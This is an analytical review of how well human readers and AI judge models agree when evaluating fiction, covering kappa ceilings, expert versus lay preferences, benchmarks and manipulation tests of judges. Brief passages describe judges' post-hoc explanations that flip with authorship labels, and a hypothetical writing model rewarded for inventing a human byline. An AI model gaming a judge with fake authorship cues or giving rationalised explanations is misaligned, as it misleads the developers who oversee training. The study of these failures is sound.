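A judge who knows the majority taste matches other readers more often than one who knows only a single reader's taste. At a kappa of 0.08, the first judge matches any other reader on 64 per cent of pairs, compared with 54 per cent for the second.

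Even these ceilings are optimistic, because they apply only when every pair is equally hard. If one pair in ten has an obvious winner and readers choose at random on the rest, kappa is again 0.1, but the perfect judge matches single readers on only 55 per cent of pairs. When pairs vary in difficulty, the ceiling lies between (1 + κ) / 2 and (1 + √κ) / 2. For a kappa of 0.4, that is between 70 and 82 per cent.

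The limit applies when the judge is compared with one reader at a time, and it is higher when the judge is compared with a group's majority vote. With a kappa of 0.1 and equally hard pairs, a perfect judge would match the majority of seven readers on 81 per cent of pairs and the majority of 21 on about 93 per cent. An accuracy of 65 per cent can therefore be close to the best possible or rather poor, depending on how many readers voted on each pair and how well they agree.

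### Groups with different tastes

The assumption of independence matters most when readers fall into stable camps. If 60 per cent of readers always prefer spare prose and the other 40 per cent always prefer ornate prose, two readers drawn at random agree 52 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.04. A judge with a single ranking for everyone can match at most 60 per cent of choices, but a judge given each reader's camp would match all of them. Adding more readers makes the average more stable, but a single ranking based on it would still be wrong for the 40 per cent who prefer ornate prose.

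There is some evidence of such camps. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) attributes conflicting verdicts on AI writing to reader profiles, which differ in the features of a text that readers reward. In *ARGUS* (2026), seven annotators decided whether online comments counted as stories, a question of classification, not merit. Their kappa was 0.40 overall, and 0.50 and 0.61 within two groups. But the researchers formed these groups from annotators who agreed with one another, which tends to raise kappa even when the differences are random. Confirming that the groups are real would require showing that their members also agree more on comments that were not used to form them.

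Kaufman and colleagues avoided this problem because they knew which raters were writers and which were students before anyone rated a story. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.71. Dividing by the square root of 0.92 × 0.93 to correct for the unreliability of both averages raises this only to 0.77, so recruiting more students would not have brought the groups into full agreement. Students and experts agreed much less about poems. The average rating from more than a hundred students had a reliability of 0.94 but correlated with the poetry experts' average at only 0.22, or 0.25 after the same correction.

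## Blind comparisons: lay and expert readers of AI fiction

In Kaufman and colleagues' study, students and professional writers put short stories in a fairly similar order, but people had written all of the stories. Lay and expert readers seem to differ more when a language model has written some of the texts. Among the earlier comparisons listed in *The Reader is the Metric*, AI texts did better than human texts in both studies with ordinary readers and worse in both studies with literary experts. Porter and Machery reported in 2024 that ordinary readers often preferred AI poems even to poems by canonical poets such as Shakespeare. The experts preferred stories from *The New Yorker* to those by models such as GPT-4, and film synopses by the writer Patricio Pron to GPT-4's.

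These studies don't show that expertise made the difference, because each used its own texts. Both expert groups compared AI writing with work by professional writers, while one lay group compared it with work by average writers. Researchers have to give experts and lay readers the same texts to separate the effect of the reader from the effect of the text.

### Lay readers and authorship labels

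Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University asked 1,682 people to rate short stories for quality and for how engaging they were, as reported in Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). People wrote three of the six stories, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on similar themes. (Il Foglio reports that every participant read all six, but other accounts say each read one.) Participants rated the AI stories higher. Weisberg tentatively attributes this to AI prose being clearer and easier to process. The AI stories usually stated their themes outright, while the human ones left readers to infer them from what the characters said and did.

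The researchers also told participants whether a person or an AI had written the story, and some of these labels were false. Readers gave higher ratings when they believed the author was a person, even though they preferred the stories that the AI had actually written.

With so many raters, the average score for each story is precise, but there were only three stories on each side. If one of the human stories was unusually dull, adding more readers would not have stopped it from skewing the comparison. Appel, Malecki and colleagues used a better design for generalizing beyond particular texts in *On the Experience of AI-Generated Stories*, where each participant read one of 100 human stories or one of 100 by ChatGPT.

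*The authenticity penalty* summarizes 16 other experiments, with 27,491 participants, on how authorship labels affect ratings. Believing that AI had written a text lowered its ratings by 6.2 per cent on average, or 0.24 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a text labelled as human would be rated above an equally good text labelled as AI about 57 per cent of the time. A comparison that reveals who wrote each text could therefore show a modest preference for human writing even if the AI writing were just as good.

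People may keep reading a story even when they rate it lower. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 people assess a story labelled as human or AI work. The AI label lowered their assessments but didn't change how long they spent reading or how much they would pay to finish the story.

### The same texts for both groups

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave the same unlabelled texts to expert and lay readers. The experts were 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The lay readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited online in the United States and Britain.

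The experts first wrote the human texts, each a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. They received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what should happen in the new passage. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. Pairing each human text with an AI text for the same author gave 150 pairs.

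For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o summarize each one, and trained the model to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left out of the training data the passage that the writers had to imitate. They then paired one text from each model with each of three human texts, which added 90 pairs.

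Three experts and about 20 lay readers judged each pair, and no expert judged a pair containing their own work. Readers chose which text was better written and which came closer to the style of the original author, whose own version of the passage appeared alongside. They had to explain each choice in two or three sentences. The researchers excluded people who rushed or used AI to write their explanations, which left 10,920 judgments, half about quality and half about style.

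| | Odds ratio, quality | Chose AI, quality | Kappa, quality | Odds ratio, style | Chose AI, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, prompted models | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 0.16 | 29% |
| Lay readers, prompted models | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Experts, fine-tuned models | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 8.16 | 74% |
| Lay readers, fine-tuned models | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 | 16.65 | 80% |

The experts usually preferred the human text to text from prompted models, while the lay readers leaned towards the AI text on quality and had no clear preference on style. The lay result resembles that of a *New York Times* quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups favoured the AI text on quality and style.

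### Reading the odds ratios

The odds ratios are easy to mistake for odds, which are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of the alternative, so a 75 per cent chance means odds of 3. Experts chose the fine-tuned text over the human one 58 per cent of the time. Reading the odds ratio of 1.87 as odds would wrongly imply that they chose it 1.87 times as often as the human text, or 65 per cent of the time.

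The difference comes from how the data enter the statistical model. Each judgment takes up two rows, one for the AI text and one for the human text, and each row records whether the reader chose that text. If readers choose the AI text with probability *p*, its odds of being chosen are p / (1 − p), and those of the human text are (1 − p) / p. Dividing the first by the second gives

OR = (p / (1 − p))²,

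and therefore

p = √OR / (1 + √OR).

This gives 58 per cent for 1.87 and 70 per cent for 5.42, both matching the probabilities in Chakrabarty and colleagues' supplement. The formula is only approximate for the prompted texts, because those ratios average over three models, but it still gives 27 per cent for the experts' judgments of quality. The experts chose the human text about two and a half times as often as the AI text, although the paper describes their preference for human writing as six- to eight-fold. The squaring doesn't affect the significance tests, because it doubles both the estimate and its standard error on the logarithmic scale.

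The experts also distinguished between the prompted models. When judging quality, they chose Claude's text 43 per cent of the time, which isn't clearly different from an even split, but they chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19 per cent of the time. Lay readers chose GPT-4o's text 62 per cent of the time, more often than either of the others.

### Half a sandwiching experiment

Chakrabarty and colleagues had both groups judge the same pairs, so their results show how far unaided lay readers are from the experts. A full sandwiching experiment would also give the lay readers help, such as AI-written critiques, and test whether it brought them closer to the experts.

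Lack of time doesn't explain why the lay readers disagreed with the experts. Two 450-word passages take about four minutes to read, and anyone can read them twice. The lay readers either missed things that the experts noticed, or noticed them and cared less.

For sandwiching, we would want to know how often a lay reader and an expert choose the same text. The paper reports only each group's overall preference and internal agreement, but these are enough to set limits. Let *A* be the average share of experts who choose the AI text and *B* the average share of lay readers. The probability that one expert and one lay reader make the same choice is

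AB + (1 − A)(1 − B) + 2C,

where *C* is the covariance, a measure of how far the two groups' preferences rise and fall together from pair to pair. For the quality of the prompted texts, the first two terms add up to 0.47. The covariance can't exceed the product of the two groups' standard deviations, and kappa determines those: the variance among pairs is κA(1 − A) for the experts, and likewise for the lay readers.

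A lay reader would therefore agree with an expert on between 39 and 55 per cent of pairs, while two experts would agree on about 77 per cent. These figures ignore sampling error and assume that the kappas describe the choice between human and AI text. Even at 55 per cent, an unaided lay reader would predict an expert's choice only slightly better than a coin toss. Help would have to raise that agreement by at least 22 percentage points to match the agreement between two experts.

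Adding more lay readers wouldn't close the gap between lay and expert judgments. If 57 per cent of lay readers favoured the AI text in every pair, the majority of a large enough panel would choose the AI text every time, but the experts mostly chose the human one. Kaufman and colleagues' students agreed much more closely with their experts, perhaps because the stories varied more in quality. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' pairs, both texts followed the same summary, so readers had to choose mainly on the prose.

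The experts' verdict isn't a neutral reference either, because the same 28 people had written the human texts and were judging fellow writers with similar training. Editors or critics might have been less attached to the kind of prose that creative writing programmes teach. The lay readers were asked which text was better written, not which one an expert would choose. Some of them might have predicted the experts' choice correctly while preferring the other text.

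### Why lay readers and experts differ

*The Reader is the Metric* tries to infer what readers value from the stories they prefer. Its data come from five earlier studies with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. The researchers computed 17 features of each story, such as average sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how much the emotional tone changes. For each reader, they trained a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, to use the differences in these features between two stories to predict which one the reader had rated higher. They used the features the forest relied on most to estimate the reader's priorities.

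The readers fell into two clusters, which the researchers call surface-focused and holistic. The surface-focused cluster, mainly lay readers, gave most weight to readability, sentence complexity and varied vocabulary. The holistic cluster, mainly experts, gave more weight to how themes develop, rhetorical variety and the story's emotional course.

This fits the disagreement over AI fiction, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, none of the five studies included both lay readers and professional critics, so the effects of expertise can't be separated from those of the different stories and rating scales. Second, the importance scores measure how much a feature such as sentence length matters to a reader, but not whether the reader likes or dislikes long sentences. Two readers with opposite tastes could therefore end up in the same cluster.

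Chakrabarty and colleagues collected more concrete explanations. In one pair, GPT-4o imitated the novelist Tony Tulathimutte in a passage about a man who comes out to everyone he knows by email. All three experts preferred the human version. Two objected to a simile that likened the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle, and two objected to an ending that spelled out or repeated what the passage had already made clear. Weisberg thinks lay readers may like AI stories partly because they state their themes directly. If so, lay readers may value as clarity the same directness that experts consider a fault.

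An assistant can point out that the last sentence repeats the point of the passage, and a lay reader who had missed the repetition may change her mind. But a reader who liked having the point made clear has no reason to change hers. If a critique did persuade her to side with the experts, her switch would count as a success in the experiment, although she might only have deferred to the critic.

### How fine-tuning changed the experts' verdict

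Fine-tuning changed the experts' preferences much more than the lay readers'. On quality, the experts chose GPT-4o's text 19 per cent of the time when the researchers only prompted the model and 58 per cent after fine-tuning, a gain of 39 points. The lay readers chose it 62 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 70 per cent after, so a developer who relied on them would have seen a gain of only 8 points. The comparison is approximate, because the fine-tuned texts covered only 30 of the 50 authors.

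The simplest explanation is that the writing improved. All three experts had preferred the human version of the Tulathimutte passage to the prompted model's, but they preferred the fine-tuned model's version to that same human text. They praised the new version for its distinctive voice, which let the character's own humour and vocabulary into the narration.

Another possibility is that the experts recognized the prompted texts as AI writing, even without labels, and marked them down for it. Pangram, a commercial program for detecting AI text, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted texts but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that experts were less likely to prefer prompted texts with higher Pangram scores, and they attribute the reversal to the removal of recognizable AI habits such as clichés.

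The analysis can't distinguish the two explanations. Pangram's scores were close to 0 for nearly all human texts and close to 1 for nearly all prompted AI texts, so the score mostly shows whether a human or an AI wrote the text. Its estimated effect on the experts' judgments of quality, −2.01 on the logarithmic scale, is almost identical to the estimated difference between AI and human texts, −2.02. Cliché density accounted for about 16 per cent of the effect, but clichés are both a fault in themselves and a sign of AI authorship. Asking the experts to guess who wrote each text would have helped, as would testing human texts with added clichés.

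The conditions also somewhat favored the AI. The fine-tuned models had learned from complete works, while the instructions gave the writers only 20 passages. The researchers generated a new AI text if the first one left out part of the summary or copied the original, and they had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies. They describe no such correction of the human texts, and the human version of the Tulathimutte passage still misspells "fantasizing".

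The evidence that experts stopped rejecting the fine-tuned texts is stronger than the evidence that they prefer them. The reported 95 per cent interval for their choices on quality runs from 52 to 64 per cent. It accounts for each expert judging many pairs, but not for three experts judging each pair. Since their kappa was 0.67, their 270 judgments contain about as much information as 115 independent ones (270 / (1 + 2 × 0.67)). Adjusting for this widens the interval to about 49 to 67 per cent, and it would be wider if it also accounted for each AI text appearing in three pairs. With new passages, the experts might have no preference, although a return to 19 per cent seems very unlikely.

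The AI texts won more than half of the quality judgments for 28 of the 30 authors, but lay readers made 63 of the 72 judgments for each author, so these results mostly reflect lay readers' preferences.

The experts' low opinion of prompted AI writing applied to particular texts by particular models, and one further round of training reversed it. A sandwiching experiment would therefore need new expert judgments whenever the writing model changes substantially. Over-optimization probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the models trained on the authors' published prose and never on the choices of either group of readers.

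Lay and expert readers still disagree more than their overall preferences suggest. An earlier analysis with fewer lay readers found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning, but with 516 lay readers the difference is clear. By the same calculation as before, a lay reader would match an expert on somewhere between 40 and 66 per cent of the fine-tuned pairs, while two experts would match on about 84 per cent. Both groups now favour AI on average, but often in different pairs, so a developer who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that lay readers could replace the experts.

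## Benchmark studies: how well judge models predict readers' verdicts

A developer who can't pay experts for every verdict may use a judge model. Researchers validate a judge by giving it texts that people have already judged and counting how often it reaches the same verdict. For pairs of texts, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the text that people preferred. Guessing gives 50 per cent. When the judge scores texts one at a time, researchers compare its ranking with the readers', often using Kendall's tau (τ). Without ties, the share of pairs that the judge and the readers put in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2, so a tau of 0.2 is equivalent to an accuracy of 60 per cent.

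Disagreement among readers limits how accurate any judge can be. Accuracy can also depend on where the human verdicts come from, because star ratings, forum votes and a writing teacher's marks may rank stories differently.

### Judging a whole novel

Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, tested judges on LongStoryEval, their collection of 600 novels from 2024 and January 2025. The novels average 121,000 tokens, or roughly 90,000 words. The collection also includes 340,000 reviews from Goodreads and each book's average rating there, from one to five stars. The judge models' training data ended before 2024, so they couldn't have memorized the books.

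Language models extracted more than 1,000 aspects of the books that reviewers had mentioned, and the researchers grouped them under eight criteria. Five concern the book itself: plot, characters, writing, world-building and themes. The other three are emotional impact, enjoyment and whether the book met the reader's expectations.

Putting a whole book into one prompt barely worked, even when the book was short enough to fit, so Yang and Jin compared three procedures that go through a book in parts.

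One procedure scores a novel's chapters separately and averages the scores. For each chapter, the judge receives the full text, a summary of the plot so far, and the book's title, genres and premise. This covers the whole novel but weights every chapter equally, so if the last of forty chapters ruins the book and scores 1 instead of 4, the average falls by less than 0.1.

In another procedure, the judge revises its verdict after reading each chapter, using a summary of the story so far and its own earlier reviews and scores. A terrible ending can then change the final score a great deal. But the judge has to understand the chapter and work out how it affects the earlier verdict at the same time, and its errors accumulate over the updates.

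The remaining procedure separates reading from judging. A model reads the chapters in order, summarizes each one, and updates a plot summary and a character analysis. The judge sees only the plot summary, the character analysis, basic facts about the book, and a few excerpts that illustrate its style. The model needs to read the book only once, and the judge can reuse the summary as often as necessary.

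| Kendall's tau with readers' average ratings | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole book in one prompt (shorter books only) | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| Chapter scores, averaged | 0.152 | 0.151 |
| Verdict updated chapter by chapter | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Summary with excerpts | 0.134 | 0.144 |

Even in the best of these results, the judge and the readers put only about 58 per cent of pairs of novels in the same order. With 150 books in the test set, each tau has a margin of error of roughly ±0.11, so the differences between the three procedures could easily be due to chance.

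Disagreement among readers can't explain such low correlations. The books average 567 reviews each. Even if two readers' ratings correlate at only 0.1, the average rating from 567 readers has a reliability of 0.98 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

The ratings probably depend on things outside the text, though. People on Goodreads choose what they read, so most of a romance's ratings come from readers who like romances. Its average rating therefore reflects both its quality and how well it fits the genre. Those readers also know who wrote the book, as did the respondents to the Dutch survey of novels.

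Yang and Jin had more success with NovelCritique, a specialized judge that works from summaries. They trained it from an open model with 8 billion parameters, using 176,000 reviews of the other 450 books. People with moderate opinions write fewer reviews, so the researchers dropped some of the rest until the mix of stars matched each book's overall ratings. They also adjusted for strict and generous reviewers by converting each rating *S* to

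S′ = μₛ + σₛ(S − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that reviewer's ratings, and μₛ and σₛ are those of the whole site.

NovelCritique reached a tau of 0.277, equivalent to ordering about 64 per cent of pairs as readers did. Its scores were also less generous than those of the untrained version of the same model. For the fantasy novel *Remedial Magic*, which readers gave an average of 2.9 stars, the untrained version gave 3.5 for plot, 4.0 for characters and 3.5 for meeting expectations, while NovelCritique gave 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5. Some of the improvement may come from learning which genres get high ratings, since NovelCritique is given each book's genres. A control model given only the title, genres and premise would show how much.

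### What a summary leaves out

A judge model that works from a summary isn't given most of the prose, so it can't assess whether the jokes are funny or the dialogue sounds natural. It can detect that the middle drags only if the summary mentions it. It may also miss contradictions. If a character dies in chapter 5 and answers the telephone in chapter 20, the summary may omit the call, and the judge will then rate the plot as consistent.

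Yang and Jin found no significant loss of accuracy when a much cheaper model wrote the summaries. This is weak reassurance, because the judge's scores barely followed readers' ratings and so had little accuracy to lose. GPT-4o's scores for writing had a tau of 0.102 with the ratings when it read the chapters and 0.045 when it read summaries and excerpts. Losing the original prose could explain the drop, but the difference is within the margin of error.

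### Forum votes and expert tests

Short stories come with far more verdicts. *LitBench* uses r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and other users vote for the ones they like. In each pair, both stories answer the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as the better story. Votes also depend on luck and timing, so the researchers filtered the pairs:

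- Each story has at least 10 votes and 50 words.
- The losing story has at most three quarters of the winner's votes.
- The winner appeared later, so it can't have won just because people had longer to vote for it.
- Winners were longer in 65 per cent of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length gave no advantage.

The training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 later pairs. The test stories average 550 words. The filters made a large difference. Without the rule about timing, a small reward model levelled off at 65 per cent accuracy despite having many more training pairs. Without the correction for length, it reached 70 per cent but mostly picked the longer story.

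The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with readers' votes on 73 per cent of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 agreed on 70 per cent, and three small open models agreed on 58 to 66 per cent. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 78 per cent after training on the other pairs.

These figures measure how well a judge predicts popularity on one forum. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or a clever punchline. In a simple statistical model of the votes, wit and dark humour counted in a story's favour, and staying with a first-person narrator's own perspective counted against it. The first version of *LitBench* cites reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

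The trained reward model did much worse on other material. The researchers had it rank 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts, then showed crowd workers the highest- and lowest-ranked stories. The workers chose the highest-ranked story only 56 per cent of the time. Low agreement among readers may explain part of this. But the model also scored between 47 and 54 per cent on four of five outside collections of writing comparisons, which consist largely of AI drafts and edits labelled by experts. It scored 67 per cent on the fifth.

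One of the collections on which it failed is named after *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of expert judgment. Eight writers and writing teachers proposed 126 measures of creativity in short fiction, which the researchers condensed into 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels earned, whether the story avoids clichés and whether it has a subtext. Ten other experts applied the tests to 48 stories of about 1,400 words each. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the rest from one-sentence summaries of those twelve plots.

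Three experts assessed each story. Their agreement on individual tests averaged a kappa of 0.41, and their counts of the tests each story passed had a correlation of 0.69. The magazine's stories passed 85 per cent of the tests, compared with 30 per cent for Claude's and 9 per cent for ChatGPT's. When the three models applied the same tests, their answers had almost no correlation with the experts'. Disagreement among the experts does not adequately explain this result, because a judge could have done well just by recognizing which stories came from the magazine. But all three models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer judges may do better.

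These tests reflect professionals' idea of quality better than votes or star ratings do, but they also favour a certain kind of story. The experts who proposed the measures refined them using a *New Yorker* story. A well-made thriller with a conventional structure and no subtext would fail several tests, even though its readers might be fully satisfied with it.

### Pairs without obvious errors

Judges can sometimes pick the better text just by noticing mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) presents WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-written texts meant to remove this advantage. The researchers first discarded texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 (unusable) to 3 (creative enough to publish). A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators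 agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

The 14 untrained judges averaged 53.9 per cent, which the paper treats as no better than chance. But individual scores varied widely. On the English pairs, Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 69 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 66, far more than luck could explain over 1,200 pairs. OpenAI's o3 scored only 42 per cent on the Chinese pairs, also too far from 50 to be luck. Unless something went wrong in the test, o3 had consistent preferences that differed from the annotators'.

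Four conventional reward models, which output a score directly, averaged 52.7 per cent. One of them was built for mathematics, and two have identical English results in all eight genres, which looks like a copying error. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before deciding reached 82 per cent in English, which the paper attributes to the reasoning. But two other models of the same type reached only 57 and 62.5 per cent, and in *LitBench*, training a model to give reasons before its verdict lowered accuracy to 72 per cent. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, and the successful model's training data may matter more.

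The paper also emphasizes how much accuracy varies by genre, and one model scored only 18 per cent on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the model judged only eleven pairs and got two right. For fiction, the 14 untrained judges average 53 per cent in English and 66 per cent in Chinese. Much of the benchmark isn't fiction, since its categories include meeting minutes, product manuals and slogans.

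The annotators followed written standards for each genre, so their labels combine creativity with genre fit. The labels also depend on more than taste, because a score of 1 can mean that a text follows a rigid template or is in the wrong language, and a judge can detect both without assessing literary quality.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tried newer judges on 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a judge picks whichever text comes first both times, it is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50 per cent on that pair. Let *A* be the overall accuracy and *f* the share of pairs on which swapping the texts changed the verdict. The accuracy on the remaining pairs is then

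(A − f/2) / (1 − f),

which gives the last column below.

| Judge, without a rubric | Accuracy | Verdict changed with the order | Accuracy when it didn't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 64% | 21% | 68% |

The newer and larger models did no better than Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model from 2025. Giving the judges a rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 57 per cent but didn't help the others. DeepSeek's model changed its verdict on most pairs but was right on 72 per cent of the rest. A developer could keep the unchanged verdicts and send the other pairs to human readers. This wouldn't help much with Kimi-K2.6, which rarely changed its verdict and was wrong on 43 per cent of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same.

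### Repeated verdicts

Judge models can also give different verdicts on the same input. Yang and Jin turned off the setting that randomizes a model's output, but the commercial models still gave the same novel noticeably different scores from run to run. They suspect that long inputs make this worse, because a model may focus on different parts of the book each time. They averaged five runs per book, which multiplied the cost by five.

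In *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction Short Stories*, Otsuka (2025) measured how consistently six models scored the same ten short stories in seven separate sessions on one day. Cronbach's alpha, here the reliability of a model's average score over the seven sessions, was 1.00 for NotebookLM, 0.96 for Grok 3, 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.81 for o3, 0.69 for ChatGPT-4.5 and 0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

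Inverting the Spearman–Brown formula gives a single-session reliability of about 0.77 for Grok 3, 0.38 for o3 and 0.07 for Gemini. Gemini's ranking in one session therefore barely predicted its ranking in the next. The instructions may have exaggerated the instability by prohibiting ties and requiring a gap of at least ten points between the best and worst stories. A model that would otherwise have rated all ten stories about equally had to produce an arbitrary order each time. NotebookLM's seven identical sets of scores don't prove good judgment, because the experiment had no human verdicts for comparison.

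Some researchers average repeated scores to reduce instability. *LLM Review* (2026), a study of story generation, has GPT-4o score each story three times and uses the average as its measure of creativity. As with the repeated sampling in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, the averaged score is more stable but can still be wrong.

The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that judge models' ratings correlate highly with people's when they rank story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly for individual stories. Averaging a judge's ratings over many stories partly cancels out its errors if those errors differ from story to story. The same judge can therefore help a developer choose between two models and still give poor feedback on each story during training.

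A judge's errors don't cancel out when they are the same for every story. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people found human and AI stories similar in quality, with significant differences on only two of eleven dimensions, both in favour of the AI stories. The judge model systematically preferred the AI stories. On some dimensions, it gave every AI story the same score, whichever model had written it. Identical scores would be useless for training, which depends on telling a model's better stories from its worse ones.

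## Manipulation tests: what sways a judge model

In a manipulation test, an experimenter changes a text on purpose to find out which features affect a judge model's verdicts. Knowing that the judge agrees with readers on, say, 70 per cent of pairs isn't enough to identify those features. The experimenter can change something that shouldn't matter, such as the author's name, and see whether the verdict stays the same, or damage the text and see whether its score falls.

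Such tests don't need readers' verdicts, because the unaltered text serves as the reference. They also avoid some of the problems caused by differences in taste, since two readers who disagree about which of two stories is better can still agree that the answer doesn't depend on which one they read first.

### Swapped authorship labels

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each from a plain account of the events and a short instruction about the style. They asked 556 people and 13 judge models which passage in each pair better matched the style. Some evaluators saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and the rest saw swapped labels, with GPT-4's passage under Queneau's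 name.

In a larger experiment, 14 models wrote their own versions of all 30 exercises, and each model judged every version against Queneau's.

| Share of choices that went to the AI passage | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4's passages | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 judge models, GPT-4's passages | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 14 judge models, passages by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

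Swapping the labels raised the AI passages' share by 14 percentage points among people and by 34 among the judge models. All 13 models shifted more than people did on average. Each swap changed the labels on both passages, so a single false label would probably have a smaller effect.

The original labels named Queneau and his translator, and a judge might reasonably take a famous stylist's name as evidence about style. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with an "award-winning AI" against an unnamed human. The bias was about as large as before in both tests. They ran these checks only on the models, so Queneau's reputation may still explain part of the effect on people.

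In the larger experiment, each judge saw the same pair with correct and with swapped labels, and chose a different passage in 32.5 per cent of 5,846 cases. Together with the net shift of 26 points, this implies that about 29 per cent of verdicts moved towards the passage labelled as human and about 3 per cent moved the other way. Random variation would move verdicts in both directions about equally, so it can't explain most of the changes.

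### Explanations that change with the label

For the exercise in Cockney dialect, the judge models chose GPT-4's passage in 9 of 39 runs with correct labels and in 35 of 39 with swapped labels. They also wrote a short explanation after each choice. Mistral Medium 3 described the passage as "standard English with occasional slang" when it was labeled correctly and as "more natural and less forced" when the labels were swapped.

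Haverals and Martin had three language models identify the criteria, such as clarity or fit with the genre, that judges used in their explanations in the larger experiment. When a judge's choice changed with the labels, the judge used at least one criterion to argue for the opposite passage in 96 per cent of cases, compared with about 1 per cent when the choice stayed the same. Among pairs where a judge used rule-following as an argument both times, it supported opposite passages in 30 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for clarity. A supervisor therefore learns little from such an explanation about whether the verdict was sound, since the judge would often have argued just as fluently for the other passage.

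One exercise required avoiding the letter "e", but GPT-4's passage used it nine times. The judge models chose this passage in 11 of 38 runs with correct labels and in 23 of 36 when it appeared under Queneau's name, and one explanation listed the supposed absence of "e" as a strength. People chose it less often under the false label (6 of 33, against 12 of 31), although a difference of that size could be chance. For a rule this exact, a developer can use a program to count the letters instead of relying on a judge model.

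Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, tested how authorship labels affect ratings of stories judged one at a time. ChatGPT 4 wrote three children's stories in Italian in the style of Roald Dahl, and four models rated them on questions such as how engaging a story was and whether it could win a literary prize. The researchers labelled each story as the work of a person, an AI or both, and collected 100 completed questionnaires for every combination of story, label and model. The models gave lower ratings to stories labelled as AI work than to those labelled as human or joint work. The 3,600 questionnaires make the averages precise, but they cover only three stories.

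In training, all the stories come from the same writing model, so a truthful label would lower all the scores and might barely change their order. But the writing model could put a label in the story. If a judge gave higher scores to stories with a human byline or a note about the author's childhood, training would reward the writing model for inventing one.

### Order, length and a model's own prose

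The order of two texts is the easiest irrelevant feature to test. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, swapping the texts changed between 11 and 62 per cent of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Suppose two writing models are equally good, and the judge picks whichever story comes first on a share *f* of pairs. A writer whose stories always came first would win all of those pairs and half of the rest, which is

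f + (1 − f) / 2 = (1 + f) / 2.

GPT-5.2 changed its verdict on 46 per cent of pairs when their order was swapped. If all of those changes favoured the first position, a writer always shown first could win 73 per cent of comparisons against an equally good opponent. Showing every pair in both orders removes this advantage but doubles the number of judgements. Much of the benchmark isn't fiction, so the figures for stories alone may differ.

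Length is harder to deal with because readers may be right to prefer a longer story. A 2,000-word story has room for a subplot that a 200-word one doesn't. Balancing the training pairs for length, as *LitBench* did, keeps a reward model from learning simply to pick the longer story, but the model may still reward padding. To find out, researchers could add paragraphs that contribute nothing and see whether the story's score rises.

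Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, whom Haverals and Martin cite, found that language models recognize and favour their own text. A model that favours its own stories may have written better ones, so a fair test compares how it judges its own prose with how other judges assess the same prose.

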